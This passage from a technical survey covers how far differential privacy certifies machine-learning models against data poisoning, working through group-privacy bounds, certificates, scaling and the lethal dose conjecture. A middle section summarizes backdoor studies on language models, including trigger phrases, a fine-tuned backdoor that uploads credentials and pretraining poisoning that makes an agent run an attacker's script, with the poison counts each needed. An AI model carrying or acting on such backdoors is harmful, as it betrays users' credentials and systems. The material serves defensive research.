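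Increasing the number of models from 100 to 10,000 only about doubles the number of poisoned examples the certificate covers. Halving μ also doubles that number, but it requires more noise or less training, which tends to make the models agree less.

### Why this beats the (ε, δ) bound

An algorithm that is exactly 0.1-GDP also satisfies many (ε, δ) guarantees, including (0.34, 10⁻⁵) and (0.16, 0.0025). These guarantees, including 0.1-GDP itself, give different limits on the losing class. The table starts from a unanimous vote of 1,000 models.

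| Examples changed | 0.1-GDP | ε = 0.34, δ = 10⁻⁵ | ε = 0.16, δ = 0.0025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 3.8% | 3.3% |
| 10 | 7.2% | 21% | 9.1% |
| 15 | 17% | over 100% | 22% |
| 20 | 32% | over 100% | 51% |
| Most changes certified | 24 | 12 | 19 |

The (ε, δ) pair with δ = 10⁻⁵, a typical value in privacy reports, certifies half as many changes as the Gaussian bound. A pair chosen to suit the vote certifies more changes, but no single pair certifies 24.

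The (ε, δ) formula is looser because it applies the same factor e^ε to rare and common outcomes. Under 0.1-GDP, one changed example can multiply the probability of a one-in-ten-thousand outcome by 1.48, but it can raise a 30% probability only to 33.6%, a factor of 1.12. At δ = 10⁻⁵, ε has to be about 0.34 to cover very rare outcomes. The formula then multiplies by e^0.34, or about 1.4, for each changed example in the group, even when the losing class is already common, so the difference compounds as the group grows.

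Dong and colleagues show that the problem also arises without Gaussian noise. They prove that, in general, no single pair (ε, δ) exactly describes how a group of changes affects an algorithm with pure differential privacy. In the last section's case of 40 poisoned examples, applying one limit to the whole group at once, either on the rise in the attacker's success or on the fall in failures, gave 98.2% at best. Applying the tighter of those limits at each change lowers that to about 77%. For a majority vote, the improvement hardly matters under pure differential privacy, because the two limits differ only once the losing class is close to one half.

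Adding Gaussian noise to a single statistic satisfies μ-GDP exactly. DP-SGD also samples its batches at random and approaches μ-GDP only as the number of steps grows, so a μ taken from that limit is approximate and does not prove a guarantee. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (2025) avoids this problem by computing the trade-off curve of the actual training run numerically and finding the smallest μ for which the Gaussian curve lies nowhere above it. This μ is valid for a finite number of steps. Dong and colleagues define neighbouring datasets by replacement, but the argument works for any definition, provided that k and μ are defined for the same kind of change.

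### The first certificates, and an error in them

Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2023) say in *Enhancing the Antidote* that they were the first to use differential privacy to certify individual predictions. They assume an attacker who knows the dataset, the learning algorithm and the voting rule, has unlimited computing power, and can add, delete or modify up to r training examples. They tested their method on MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles).

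The method trains many copies of a model with DP-SGD and then certifies each test input separately.

1. Run the input through every model and find the two classes with the most votes.
2. Calculate a lower confidence limit on the winner's probability and an upper one on the runner-up's.
3. For a given r, use group privacy to calculate how far poisoning could lower the first and raise the second.
4. Search for the largest r at which the winner still comes out ahead.

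A variant averages the models' scores instead of counting votes. A model that is 60% confident in "dog" then contributes 0.6 rather than a full vote, so the average reflects its confidence. The proof still holds because the privacy bound on probabilities also applies to the average of any score between 0 and 1.

For step 3, Liu and colleagues measured privacy with Rényi DP, whose order α > 1 sets how heavily it weights outcomes that are much more likely on one dataset than on the other. If the Rényi privacy loss for r changes is ε, an outcome with probability p on one dataset has probability at most (e^ε · p)^((α−1)/α) on the other. They also proposed a group privacy theorem for DP-SGD. Each example enters a batch with probability q (the sampling rate γ of earlier sections), so at least one of r poisoned examples enters with probability 1 − (1 − q)^r. Their theorem replaces q with this probability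 in the formula for one example and leaves the noise multiplier σ unchanged.

Liu and colleagues use an incorrect theorem to calculate their guarantees, which they claim in their abstract are "more than twice as large as those provided by prior certifications". Saxena and colleagues pointed out the error in 2026 in an appendix to *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*. Clipping limits one example's contribution to a batch to length C, but r examples whose gradients point the same way can contribute rC. The noise therefore has to hide a shift up to r times as large, which is equivalent to dividing σ by r.

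The error is clear when q = 1, meaning that every example enters every batch. Then 1 − (1 − q)^r equals 1 for every r, so the theorem of Liu and colleagues gives the same privacy guarantee for a thousand poisoned examples as for one, even though a thousand aligned gradients move the sum further than one does.

When the sampling rate is small, the error is harder to notice because most batches contain at most one poisoned example. With 50 poisoned examples and q = 0.00256, the rate that Saxena and colleagues use for CIFAR-10, about 88% of batches contain none, 11% contain one and 0.7% contain two or more. But eight passes through the data take 3,125 steps, so about 23 steps use a batch with two or more poisoned examples, and a proof has to account for them.

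The corrected theorem uses the sampling rate 1 − (1 − q)^r and the noise multiplier σ/r. It is valid but very conservative, because it treats every batch that contains any of the 50 poisoned examples as though it contained all 50. The general method of Liu and colleagues (steps 1 to 4) works with any valid group privacy bound, but their published certificates rely on the faulty theorem, so the claim of a twofold improvement currently lacks a valid proof.

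### Certifying with the whole privacy profile

Saxena and colleagues avoid both the error and the excessive caution by counting how many poisoned examples a batch contains. With k added examples and sampling rate γ, this number follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in k tosses of a biased coin. If a batch contains j poisoned examples, they can shift the sum of clipped gradients by up to jC. The whole group's effect on one training step is then a weighted mixture of bell curves centred at 0, 1, 2, ..., k in units of C, each with standard deviation σ.

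An attacker with k changes can use them all for additions, all for removals, or for any combination of the two, which gives k + 1 cases. The researchers calculate a guarantee for each case and certify the prediction only if it holds in every case. This gives better results than a single guarantee for all cases, which would have to allow for the worst features of every case together, even though no single attack has them all. They demonstrate the difference for 100 changes, but the amount of calculation grows with k.

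For each case, they compute a privacy profile, the smallest valid δ for every ε. Each point on the profile gives a limit on the majority's probability after poisoning, which cannot fall below

e^(−ε) · (p₁ − δ(ε)),

where p₁ is the majority's probability before the change. The method takes the ε that gives the highest limit. Here ε can be negative. A negative value corresponds to bounding how far the other classes can rise rather than how far the majority can fall, and it gives the better limit when the majority is large. The same formula with 1 − p₂ in place of p₁ limits how far the probability of all classes except the runner-up can fall. If the two limits add up to more than 1, the majority stays ahead of the runner-up.

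Dong and colleagues proved that a full privacy profile contains the same information as a trade-off curve, for neighbouring relations that work the same way in both directions. Saxena and colleagues extend the result to one-directional relations such as "three additions and two removals". Profiles are more practical than curves because programs can combine them numerically. The privacy losses of successive training steps add up, so a program can compute the distribution of the total loss by combining the distributions for each step. Saxena and colleagues used Google's differential privacy library, which rounds its results so that they never understate the privacy loss.

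Their experiments start from a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs. They train it further with DP-SGD on MNIST or CIFAR-10, using σ = 3, C = 1 and an average batch size of 128. They keep the batch-normalization statistics fixed at their ImageNet values because batch normalization ordinarily rescales each image's signals using the other images in the batch. A poisoned image could then alter the gradients of clean ones, and clipping would no longer be enough to limit its influence. The certificates cover poisoning of MNIST or CIFAR-10 but not of ImageNet, because the guarantee does not extend to the starting weights.

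The researchers observe that with so much noise and such a low sampling rate, each step behaves almost like plain Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ/γ. T steps then give μ ≈ γ√T/σ, or about 0.048 for eight passes through CIFAR-10. A unanimous vote of 1,000 such models would certify a prediction against about 50 additions or removals out of 50,000 images, or 0.1%. Training longer lowers this number because μ grows with the square root of T. After 15 passes, the vote would certify fewer than 40.

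### Adding protection against triggers

Like the group privacy bound, the guarantee from a vote over private models holds only if the test image is unchanged. To cover an attacker who also modifies that image, Saxena and colleagues add Gaussian noise to it before each model classifies it. The noise makes slightly different versions of the image hard to tell apart, just as private training produces similar models from neighbouring datasets. They can therefore treat the noise as one more private step and combine its privacy loss with that of training.

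If training were exactly Gaussian, the combination would have a simple form. Let the attacker move the test image by a distance of at most ρ (the square root of the summed squared pixel changes), and let the noise have standard deviation s. Independent Gaussian steps combine like the sides of a right triangle, so a two-class vote is safe while

√((kμ)² + (ρ/s)²) < Φ⁻¹(p).

With μ = 0.1 and a unanimous vote of 1,000 models, the certificate covers 24 poisoned examples if the test image stays fixed. It covers 22 if the attacker can also move the image by one standard deviation of the noise, and 14 if by two. Allowing for small changes to the test image therefore reduces the number of poisoned examples covered only slightly, provided that the models can still classify noisy images reliably.

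The joint certificate covers faint triggers spread over an image, but a solid patch like the white square in the first section is far too large a change for it. In one MNIST experiment, Saxena and colleagues set both the standard deviation of the noise and the largest permitted change to 0.2. If pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), turning a black four-by-four square white moves the image by a distance of 4, which is 20 standard deviations of the noise and too large for any achievable majority to certify against.

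### Certificates that do not need private training

A majority vote can resist poisoning without differential privacy if each poisoned example affects only some of the models. In deep partition aggregation, the defender divides the data into separate parts, trains an ordinary model on each and takes a vote. Inserting or deleting an example changes only one part, and so at most one vote. *Run-Off Election* (2023) points out that these certificates are deterministic. The defender counts every vote instead of estimating a probability from a sample, so the certificate has no confidence level and is not limited by the number of samples.

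With partitioning, the number of parts sets the limit instead. With 100 parts, even a unanimous vote is guaranteed to hold against at most 49 changes, about the same as the 50 or so in the DP-SGD calculation for CIFAR-10. However, each of the 100 models trains on only 500 images, while every DP-SGD model trains on all 50,000, with noise added during training. Saxena and colleagues plot certified accuracy for both methods on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but they claim an improvement only over earlier accounting for DP-SGD, not over partitioning.

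Partitioning can also be combined with test-time noise. If one of the N models is chosen at random, k changes to the training data can affect it with probability at most k/N. Otherwise the model is unchanged, and only the guarantee from the test-time noise matters. The combined privacy profile is therefore k/N + (1 − k/N)·δ(ε), where δ(ε) is the profile of the noise alone.

Rose and Oprea also randomize the data rather than the training algorithm. They train many models, each on its own noisy random subsample, and take a vote over them. The proof treats the learner as a black box, so the learner doesn't need to clip gradients or add noise to them.

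Their framework assumes an attacker who can replace examples but not insert or delete them. It can limit the size of each change as well as the number of changes, which makes it useful against clean-label attacks, where the attacker alters pixels only slightly. A DP-SGD certificate for the training set is no stronger when the alterations are small, because it allows for arbitrary replacement of each example.

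To certify a prediction, Rose and Oprea use f-divergences, which measure how far apart two probability distributions are. These include the hockey-stick divergence, which defines the privacy profile, and the Rényi divergence has a similar role in their method. They first calculate how far the permitted attacks can move the distribution of randomized data. Then they take the probabilities of the winning class, the runner-up and everything else. Among all triples within the permitted divergence of the observed one, they find the smallest lead for the winner. If that lead is still positive, they certify the prediction. This optimization problem is small however large the neural network is.

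The divergence is difficult to calculate because there are so many possible subsamples. Rose and Oprea pair each clean subsample with the poisoned subsample drawn from the same positions in the dataset, and group the pairs by how many altered examples they contain. If a pair contains no altered examples, its two subsamples are identical and add nothing to the divergence. The other pairs contribute in proportion to how often they occur and how visible the alterations remain under the noise. The framework reproduces several earlier certificates as special cases, including those for bagging, which uses random subsamples without noise.

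Suppose the defender trains each model on 100 examples drawn at random, with replacement, from a dataset of 50,000, and the attacker has altered 50 of the 50,000. About 90% of the models are trained on no altered examples, so poisoning can change the probability of any answer by at most about 10 percentage points, even without noise. The outcome of a unanimous vote of 1,000 models would stay the same with more than 300 altered examples, several times as many as in the DP-SGD calculation. But each model would have only 100 examples to learn from, and on a task as hard as CIFAR-10 the vote would rarely be unanimous or correct.

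## How many poisoned examples can the guarantee withstand?

Developers who train neural networks with differential privacy often accept an ε between 1 and 10. At those values, the guarantee withstands fewer than ten poisoned examples. Heavier noise and larger datasets can raise the number to dozens or hundreds, but attackers may control tens of thousands of examples in a web-scale dataset.

### Certified counts at common privacy levels

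Suppose a defender takes a vote among differentially private models that choose between two classes, and each model picks the winning class with a probability of at least 99%. To establish that probability with 99.9% confidence, the defender needs 688 models that all agree. The table gives the largest number of examples that can change while the losing class's probability provably stays below one half, first using the (ε, δ) group privacy formula and then the Gaussian DP bound.

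| ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ | Changes certified by the (ε, δ) formula | Matching μ | Changes certified by Gaussian DP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 39 | 0.033 | 71 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 0.14 | 16 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.27 | 8 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.93 | 2 |
| 8 | 0 | 1.67 | 1 |

The losing class starts at 1%, so e^(kε) can reach about 50 in the (ε, δ) formula, and k must be below 3.9/ε. For Gaussian DP, k must be below 2.33/μ, where μ is chosen so that a Gaussian mechanism has exactly the stated ε at δ = 10⁻⁵. The last column therefore applies only to training whose whole privacy profile is at least as good as that mechanism's. If ε refers to adding or removing an example, each overwritten example counts as two changes, so the eight changes at ε = 1 cover only four overwritten examples.

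Training more models for the vote hardly helps. Certifying 250 changes at ε = 1 would require the losing class to have a clean probability of about 10⁻⁹⁷⁷, and confirming that would take more sampled models than anyone could train. The only realistic way to certify 250 changes is to lower ε, to about 0.025 if the majority is 99%.

### How the count grows with the dataset

The size of the training set does not appear in the table, but it affects how small μ can be. One poisoned example enters a batch with probability γ and can then shift the sum of clipped gradients by C. On average it shifts each step by γC, while the noise has standard deviation σC. When the noise is large relative to the sampling rate, one step therefore behaves roughly like Gaussian DP with μ = γ/σ. Over T steps, this gives the approximation used for CIFAR-10 in the previous section:

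μ ≈ γ√T/σ.

The approximation is also accurate only when σ is well above 1. In the limit of many steps, √(e^(1/σ²) − 1) replaces 1/σ, which makes μ 3% larger at σ = 3 and 31% larger at σ = 1.

With an average batch size B and E passes through N examples, γ = B/N and T = EN/B. Substituting these gives μ ≈ √(EB/N)/σ, and the condition k < Φ⁻¹(p)/μ for a two-class vote becomes

k < Φ⁻¹(p) · σ · √(N/(EB)).

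If B, E, σ and the majority p stay the same, the certified count k grows with the square root of N, so the guarantee eventually covers any fixed number of poisoned examples. But the certified fraction k/N shrinks as 1/√N, so an attacker who controls any fixed fraction of the data eventually exceeds it.

Saxena and colleagues used σ = 3, B = 128 and eight passes in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*. With these settings and p = 99%, the formula gives 48 changes for CIFAR-10's 50,000 images and 53 for MNIST's 60,000. The second column of the next table uses these settings for larger datasets.

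| Training examples | Certified with B = 128, σ = 3 | Certified if B and σ grow with N | Examples held by an attacker with 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 48 | 48 | 5 |
| 5 million | 487 | 4,876 | 500 |
| 500 million | 4,876 | about 488,000 | 50,000 |

In the second column, an attacker who controls 0.01% of the data has more poisoned examples than the guarantee can withstand once the dataset reaches just under 5 million examples. The guarantee covers an attacker with 250 poisoned examples once the dataset exceeds about 1.3 million.

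The third column drops the assumption that B and σ are constant. After division by the batch size, the noise on each update has standard deviation νC, with ν = σ/B. In terms of ν, the certified fraction is

k/N < Φ⁻¹(p) · ν/√T.

The result does not depend on the size of the dataset. A developer with 100 times as much data could make the batches 100 times larger and raise σ by the same factor. Training would then take the same number of steps with the same noise on each, and the guarantee would cover the same fraction of a much larger dataset. But the extra data would no longer reduce the noise in training, so the developer has to choose how much of its benefit goes to making the private model more accurate and how much to making it harder to poison.

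### How many examples attackers control

An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or 40,000 images, through expired domains. With the settings in the second column above, the guarantee for 400 million examples would cover 4,361 poisoned examples.

Text datasets are vulnerable to poisoning too. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini and colleagues (2023) argued that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in Wikipedia, according to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). That would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a common dataset for pretraining language models.

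Souly and colleagues asked how much of this access an attacker would need. They pretrained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained models of every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the larger models saw far more clean data. They also trained models of the two smallest sizes on half and twice as many tokens per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

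The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the researchers saw no successful attack with 100. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity, a measure of how hard text is to predict, by more than 50. With 250 documents, the trigger raised it by more than 200. The attack worked about equally well across model sizes, even though those documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest model and only 0.00016% for the largest. Fine-tuning gave the same pattern. When the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples required.

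The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens. In a training set of 260 billion tokens, the share that Carlini and colleagues considered feasible would be about 700 million tokens.

Two studies from 2026 show that the number of poisoned examples an attack needs depends on the behaviour it targets. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model that can run commands, so that it would upload the user's credentials once the system date reached 2026. Across 161 runs, they varied the number of poisoned and clean examples separately. They counted the backdoor as installed if it fired on at least 90% of triggered requests. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that level, and success became common from about 1,000. The share of poisoned data did not predict success, since at least 750 poisoned examples were needed even when they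 made up almost half of the training set. Near the threshold, the outcome depended on the random seed. Four runs on the same mixture had attack success rates from 23% to 99.7%.

The attacker in *SilentCall* trains and publishes the model, so private training would not stop the attack. The counts still help estimate what such a behaviour requires. These training sets held at most 6,362 examples. At that size, the settings in the second column would certify 17 changes.

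Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned only the pretraining data, then used clean data to train the models to use a command line. They wanted the finished agent to download and run an attacker's script. When the trigger was a rare string in the input, 2,500 poisoned documents in 100 billion tokens had little effect on a four-billion-parameter model. In a single training run, the model produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of prompts. At 200 times that poisoning rate, or roughly 500,000 documents, the average over three runs was 10.5%. When the trigger was instead file paths containing a company's name, the figure reached 92.7% at the higher rate.

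The number of documents is also an imperfect measure of the attacker's effort. Hu and colleagues used 2,500 documents averaging about 200 tokens each, while Souly and colleagues used 250 averaging 1,680. The two attacks therefore used similar amounts of text, about 500,000 and 420,000 tokens.

### A language model pretrained with differential privacy

Google pretrained VaultGemma (2025), a language model with one billion parameters, with DP-SGD and states a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. If the privacy profile is roughly Gaussian, the guarantee corresponds to μ ≈ 0.33.

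Pretraining 688 such models to hold a vote is impractical, but the same calculation also limits the chance that a single run goes wrong. If 1% of clean runs would produce a model that does what the attacker wants, seven poisoned sequences can raise that chance to at most just under one half. With the (ε, δ) formula, the limit stays below one half for only one sequence. Even if just one clean run in a million would produce such a model, the limit stays below one half for only 14 sequences.

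These figures are for sequences, but attackers publish documents, which can span several sequences. With sequences of 1,024 tokens, a 1,680-token document that starts at a random position in a sequence spans two or three of them, and 2.6 on average. The seven sequences that the guarantee withstands therefore correspond to only two or three such documents. If 250 of these documents were scattered through a large dataset, they would affect about 660 sequences, more than 90 times as many as the guarantee withstands.

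The number of poisoned documents the guarantee can withstand also depends on how the developer cuts documents into sequences. Suppose a program joins all the documents into one long stream and cuts it every 1,024 tokens. Inserting one document then shifts every later cut and so changes every later sequence. Formally, a single document of a few hundred words could use up the whole guarantee. To avoid this, the program has to build sequences so that a new document affects only a few of them. A guarantee that protected whole documents would also remove the problem, but clipping would then have to limit the combined contribution of all the sequences in a document.

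The formula for the certified fraction gives a rough estimate of the noise needed to cover the attack of Souly and colleagues. Their 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens, or about 254 million sequences of this length. Covering 660 of them over 10,000 steps, with p = 99%, requires noise with a standard deviation of about 0.00011C in each coordinate of the averaged update. Because the update has 13 billion coordinates, the full noise vector would be about 13 times as long as C, while the average of the clipped gradients can never be longer than C. This does not by itself prevent learning, because the noise is spread over so many directions, but it shows why a developer cannot simply choose a much smaller ε for a large model.

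An attack with eight poisoned sequences, or 250 documents, might still fail against VaultGemma. Souly and colleagues trained their models without differential privacy, and clipping and noise may stop an attack that the guarantee does not exclude.

### Can better accounting raise the count?

The (ε, δ) column is weak partly because of the mathematics used to extend a guarantee from one example to k. *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling via Mixture of Gaussians* (Ganesh, 2024) removes this part of the weakness. The usual method calculates a guarantee for one example and then applies the group privacy formula. To reach a reasonable δ for the group, it needs an extremely small δ for the single example, and accounting software can fail at such values. For 2,000 steps with γ = 0.01, σ = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the software Ganesh tested reported an infinite ε for any group of nine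 or more.

Ganesh instead analyses the group directly by counting how many poisoned examples enter each batch, as Saxena and colleagues later did. He also covers batches of fixed size, where each poisoned example replaces a clean one, so j of them can shift the sum by up to 2jC instead of jC. With this method ε grew almost in proportion to k, even when it reached about 50, whereas with the older method it grew exponentially.

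*Unified Mechanism-Specific Amplification by Subsampling and Group Privacy Amplification* (Schuchardt, Stoian and colleagues, 2024) extended this kind of analysis to other ways of sampling batches and other definitions of neighbouring datasets. Its bounds were also significantly better than the traditional group privacy results, including over many training steps. Saxena and colleagues built their certificates on this work.

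The Gaussian column of the first table already includes most of this improvement, because tight accounting gives nearly the same answer as Gaussian DP when the noise is large and the sampling rate is small.

Ganesh's guarantees are tight when the adversary sees the model after every step, meaning that some loss function and some pair of datasets attain them exactly. Someone who poisons a dataset usually doesn't see the intermediate models, and the attack's success depends only on the final one. A guarantee that covered only the final model might therefore be much stronger.

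His own worst-case example suggests otherwise. The model has a single parameter θ, clean examples have a gradient of zero, and each poisoned example has a gradient of −1, which always pushes θ upwards. With C = 1 and θ measured in units of the learning rate, noise alone gives θ a standard deviation of σ√T after T steps, while k poisoned examples push it up by kγT on average. The ratio of this average push to the standard deviation is kγ√T/σ, which is k times the approximate μ.

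If the model gives the attacker's answer whenever θ ends above a threshold that only 1% of clean runs exceed, that threshold is about 390 with the CIFAR-10 settings. Each poisoned example enters eight batches on average, so 48 of them push θ up by 384 and 49 push it up by 392. The 49th makes the attacker's answer more likely than not, and this is exactly where the certificate stops. The attacker needs no intermediate models because the final θ contains the sum of all the pushes.

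At lower noise, analysing only the final model can give a smaller ε. *Privacy Amplification for Matrix Mechanisms* (Choquette-Choo, Ganesh and colleagues, 2023) analyses linear losses like the one in this example. With σ = 1, a sampling rate of 1/128 and δ = 10⁻⁶, ignoring the intermediate models reduced ε from 0.806 to 0.291. For the nonconvex losses of neural networks, Ganesh conjectures that the improvement is marginal and may be zero. The known improvements rely on extra assumptions, such as a convex loss.

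Proving robustness to substantially more poisoned examples would therefore require facts about the model and the data, which the privacy guarantee does not use. In the worst case, the poisoned examples all push the model in the same direction, as strongly as clipping allows, throughout training. Real poisons may be weaker, since an example's gradient usually shrinks once the model has learned it, but a proof would have to establish how much weaker they are for a particular network.

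### A limit on any defence

Some attacks are too large for any defence, private or not. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose a formula for this limit. Suppose the most data-efficient learner needs n clean examples to classify a particular input accurately. They conjecture that no defence can stay accurate on that input if the attacker may change more than N/n of the N training examples, up to a constant factor. The conjecture assumes that the attacker can insert and remove examples and knows the distribution of the clean data.

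If an attacker has poisoned one in every n examples, a random sample of n examples contains one poisoned example on average. A learner that needs n examples to learn the task is therefore likely to train on at least one poisoned example.

Wang and colleagues make this more precise by comparing two worlds in which the same input has different correct labels. Let d be the total variation distance between the worlds' data distributions, meaning the largest difference in the probability of any event under the two distributions. Suppose d = 0.001.

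1. A learner has to tell the two worlds apart to label the input correctly. With n clean examples, the probability of any given conclusion can differ between the worlds by at most nd. For a difference of 0.9, the learner needs at least 900 examples.
2. An attacker can make a dataset from the first world look exactly like one from the second by changing a fraction d of it on average. For a million examples, that is about 1,000 changes.
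3. After those changes, no algorithm can tell which world produced the data, however much computing power it has.

When the worlds differ less, a learner needs more clean data and an attacker has to make fewer changes. Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture for several simplified tasks, including one where each class forms a round Gaussian cloud of points, but not in general.

Under the conjecture, the number of poisoned examples that the best possible guarantee can withstand on a fixed task grows in proportion to the dataset size, N. With private training at a fixed batch size and noise multiplier, the number grows only as √N. Raising the batch size and noise multiplier with N restores proportional growth. Deep partition aggregation, which trains separate models on separate parts of the data, also achieves it. With parts of 500 examples, 5 million examples give 10,000 parts, and a unanimous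 vote withstands 4,999 insertions or deletions. Each model learns from only 500 examples, so the method works only where that is enough. Wang and colleagues found that better data augmentation, which creates altered copies of training images, doubled the method's certified robustness on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on a set of traffic signs, without loss of accuracy. They attribute the gain to models that need fewer examples.

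The limit applies to each input separately, and the inputs that are hardest to learn are the easiest to poison. In one of the tasks for which Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture, the labels of different inputs are unrelated, so a learner can only memorize them. With m equally common inputs, each appears about N/m times in the training set, and a number of changes proportional to N/m is enough to defeat any defence. A language model's knowledge of an obscure fact may be similar. If 250 documents in a huge dataset mention the fact, nothing else in the data bears on it, and an attacker adds a comparable number of false documents, the learner cannot tell which are true, however much clean text there is on other subjects.

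## When can a private algorithm withstand a constant fraction of bad data?

Group privacy can guarantee that an algorithm withstands a fixed percentage of bad data in a dataset of any size if its probability of failing on clean data shrinks exponentially as the dataset grows. Some private algorithms for simple statistical tasks, such as estimating an average, meet this condition, but neural networks trained with DP-SGD do not.

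### Why rare failures make an algorithm robust

Let β be the probability that an algorithm with pure ε-differential privacy gives a bad answer on clean data. By group privacy, k changed examples can raise this probability to at most

e^(kε) · β.

This limit stays below 1 when k is less than (1/ε)·ln(1/β). The earlier examples started from probabilities of 1% or 2%, for which ln(1/β) is only about 4. But if β = e^(−cN) for some constant c, the condition becomes k < cN/ε, so the bad data can be any fraction of the dataset below c/ε, regardless of N.

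Suppose N people answer a yes-or-no question, and 70% answer yes. A private algorithm counts the yes answers, adds random noise, and reports "yes" if the result exceeds N/2. Changing one record changes the count by at most 1, so Laplace noise with scale 1/ε is enough for ε-differential privacy. This noise falls below −x with probability ½e^(−εx). The true count exceeds N/2 by 0.2N, so the report is wrong with probability β = ½e^(−0.2εN). The table uses ε = 0.1.

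| People surveyed | Failure on clean data | Changes that keep failures below 1% | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 60 | 12% |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 160 | 16% |
| 10,000 | 7 × 10⁻⁸⁸ | 1,960 | 19.6% |
| 1,000,000 | about 10⁻⁸⁶⁸⁶ | 199,960 | almost 20% |

An attacker who changes k answers from "yes" to "no" reduces the margin from 0.2N to 0.2N − k, and the failure probability rises to exactly e^(kε)·β, the maximum that group privacy allows. No method could offer a much better guarantee, because after 0.2N such changes the data no longer contain a majority for "yes".

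A very small ε would also raise (1/ε)·ln(1/β). But at ε = 1/N, replacing the entire dataset would change the probability of any output by at most a factor of e, so the algorithm could learn almost nothing from its data.

### The theorem and its conditions

Georgiev and Hopkins (2022), in *Privacy Induces Robustness*, turned this argument into a general theorem. It assumes an (ε, δ)-private algorithm and, for each clean dataset, a set of good answers that the algorithm returns with probability at least 1 − β. It needs no assumption about where the data come from. After k replaced examples, the algorithm fails with probability at most

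e^(kε) · (β + kδ).

In *From Robustness to Privacy and Back*, Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou (2023) call the version with δ = 0 folklore and state it for estimators, algorithms that infer a property of a population from a sample. If a private estimator is within α of the truth with probability 1 − β, then after ln(1/γ)/ε changes to the sample it is still within α with probability at least 1 − β/γ, for any γ between 0 and 1.

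A nonzero δ must be exponentially small too. In the survey of 10,000 people, a guarantee with ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ would cover 33 changes instead of 1,960, even if β were zero. Covering 1,900 would require a δ of about 10⁻⁸⁸. Georgiev and Hopkins note that researchers conventionally make δ only polynomially small, such as 1/N².

This obstacle comes partly from describing privacy with a single pair (ε, δ). If the survey used Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10, it would satisfy 0.1-Gaussian DP, and the Gaussian group bound would cover 1,976 changes. Either kind of noise is tiny compared with the margin, which is what matters.

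### Which private algorithms fail rarely enough

An ordinary randomized algorithm that fails often is easy to fix by running it many times and combining the answers. Georgiev and Hopkins point out that repetition weakens privacy, because every run uses the same data. Suppose each run gives a wrong yes-or-no answer 5% of the time. The majority's failure probability β falls by a factor of about 2.3 with every extra run, so after m runs ln(1/β) is roughly 0.83m. But the combined ε is also m times as large, so (1/ε)·ln(1/β) stays at about 0.83 divided by the ε of a single run, whatever m is. The certificates described earlier avoid this growth in ε by bounding each model separately, but the number of changes they cover then depends on how often a single model is right.

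Some algorithms achieve a tiny β in a single run, such as those that estimate the mean of a Gaussian distribution in d dimensions to within a distance α. When ε is no larger than α, the best known methods need a number of examples proportional to ln(1/β)/(αε), plus a number that does not depend on β. With plenty of data, β can therefore be about e^(−cαεN) for some constant c. Dividing ln(1/β) by ε shows that the algorithm can withstand about cαN changes, a constant fraction of the data that does not depend on ε. This fraction grows with the allowed error α.

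The result depends on whether ln(1/β) is added to the rest of the data requirement or multiplies it. Georgiev and Hopkins studied this for a mean vector with at most s nonzero entries. Their slower algorithm needs about (s² + ln(1/β))/(α²ε) examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, and their faster one needs about s²·ln(1/β)/(α²ε). With enough data, the theorem shows that the slower algorithm tolerates corruption of roughly α² of the examples, but the faster one only α²/s², which is 400 times less when s = 20. The faster algorithm might still resist more bad data, but its privacy guarantee does not prove it.

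Limited computing time can also prevent a private algorithm from withstanding bad data. In parity learning, each example is a list of signs (+1 or −1), and its label is the product of the signs in a hidden subset of positions. When all labels are correct, solving linear equations finds the subset quickly, and there is also a fast private method. When a constant fraction of labels may be false, the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no fast method is known or expected. Georgiev and Hopkins prove that a fast private learner that failed rarely enough would also solve the version with false labels, so no such learner exists unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Private learners that may take exponential time can fail that rarely.

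### Building private estimators from robust ones

Robustness can also help with privacy. Statisticians have studied estimators that resist bad data since the 1960s, and *Differential Privacy and Robust Statistics* (Dwork and Lei, 2009) uses several of them as starting points for private algorithms. In a longer draft with the same title, Dwork and Lei (2008) contrast the average, which a single extreme value can move arbitrarily far, with the median, which is much more stable.

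A robust estimator is not automatically private. Its stability usually holds for data from a well-behaved distribution, whereas privacy has to hold for every possible dataset. For example, if half the values in a dataset are 0 and half are 100, changing one value can move the median a long way. Dwork and Lei handle such cases with a procedure called Propose-Test-Release. It estimates the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the data, as follows.

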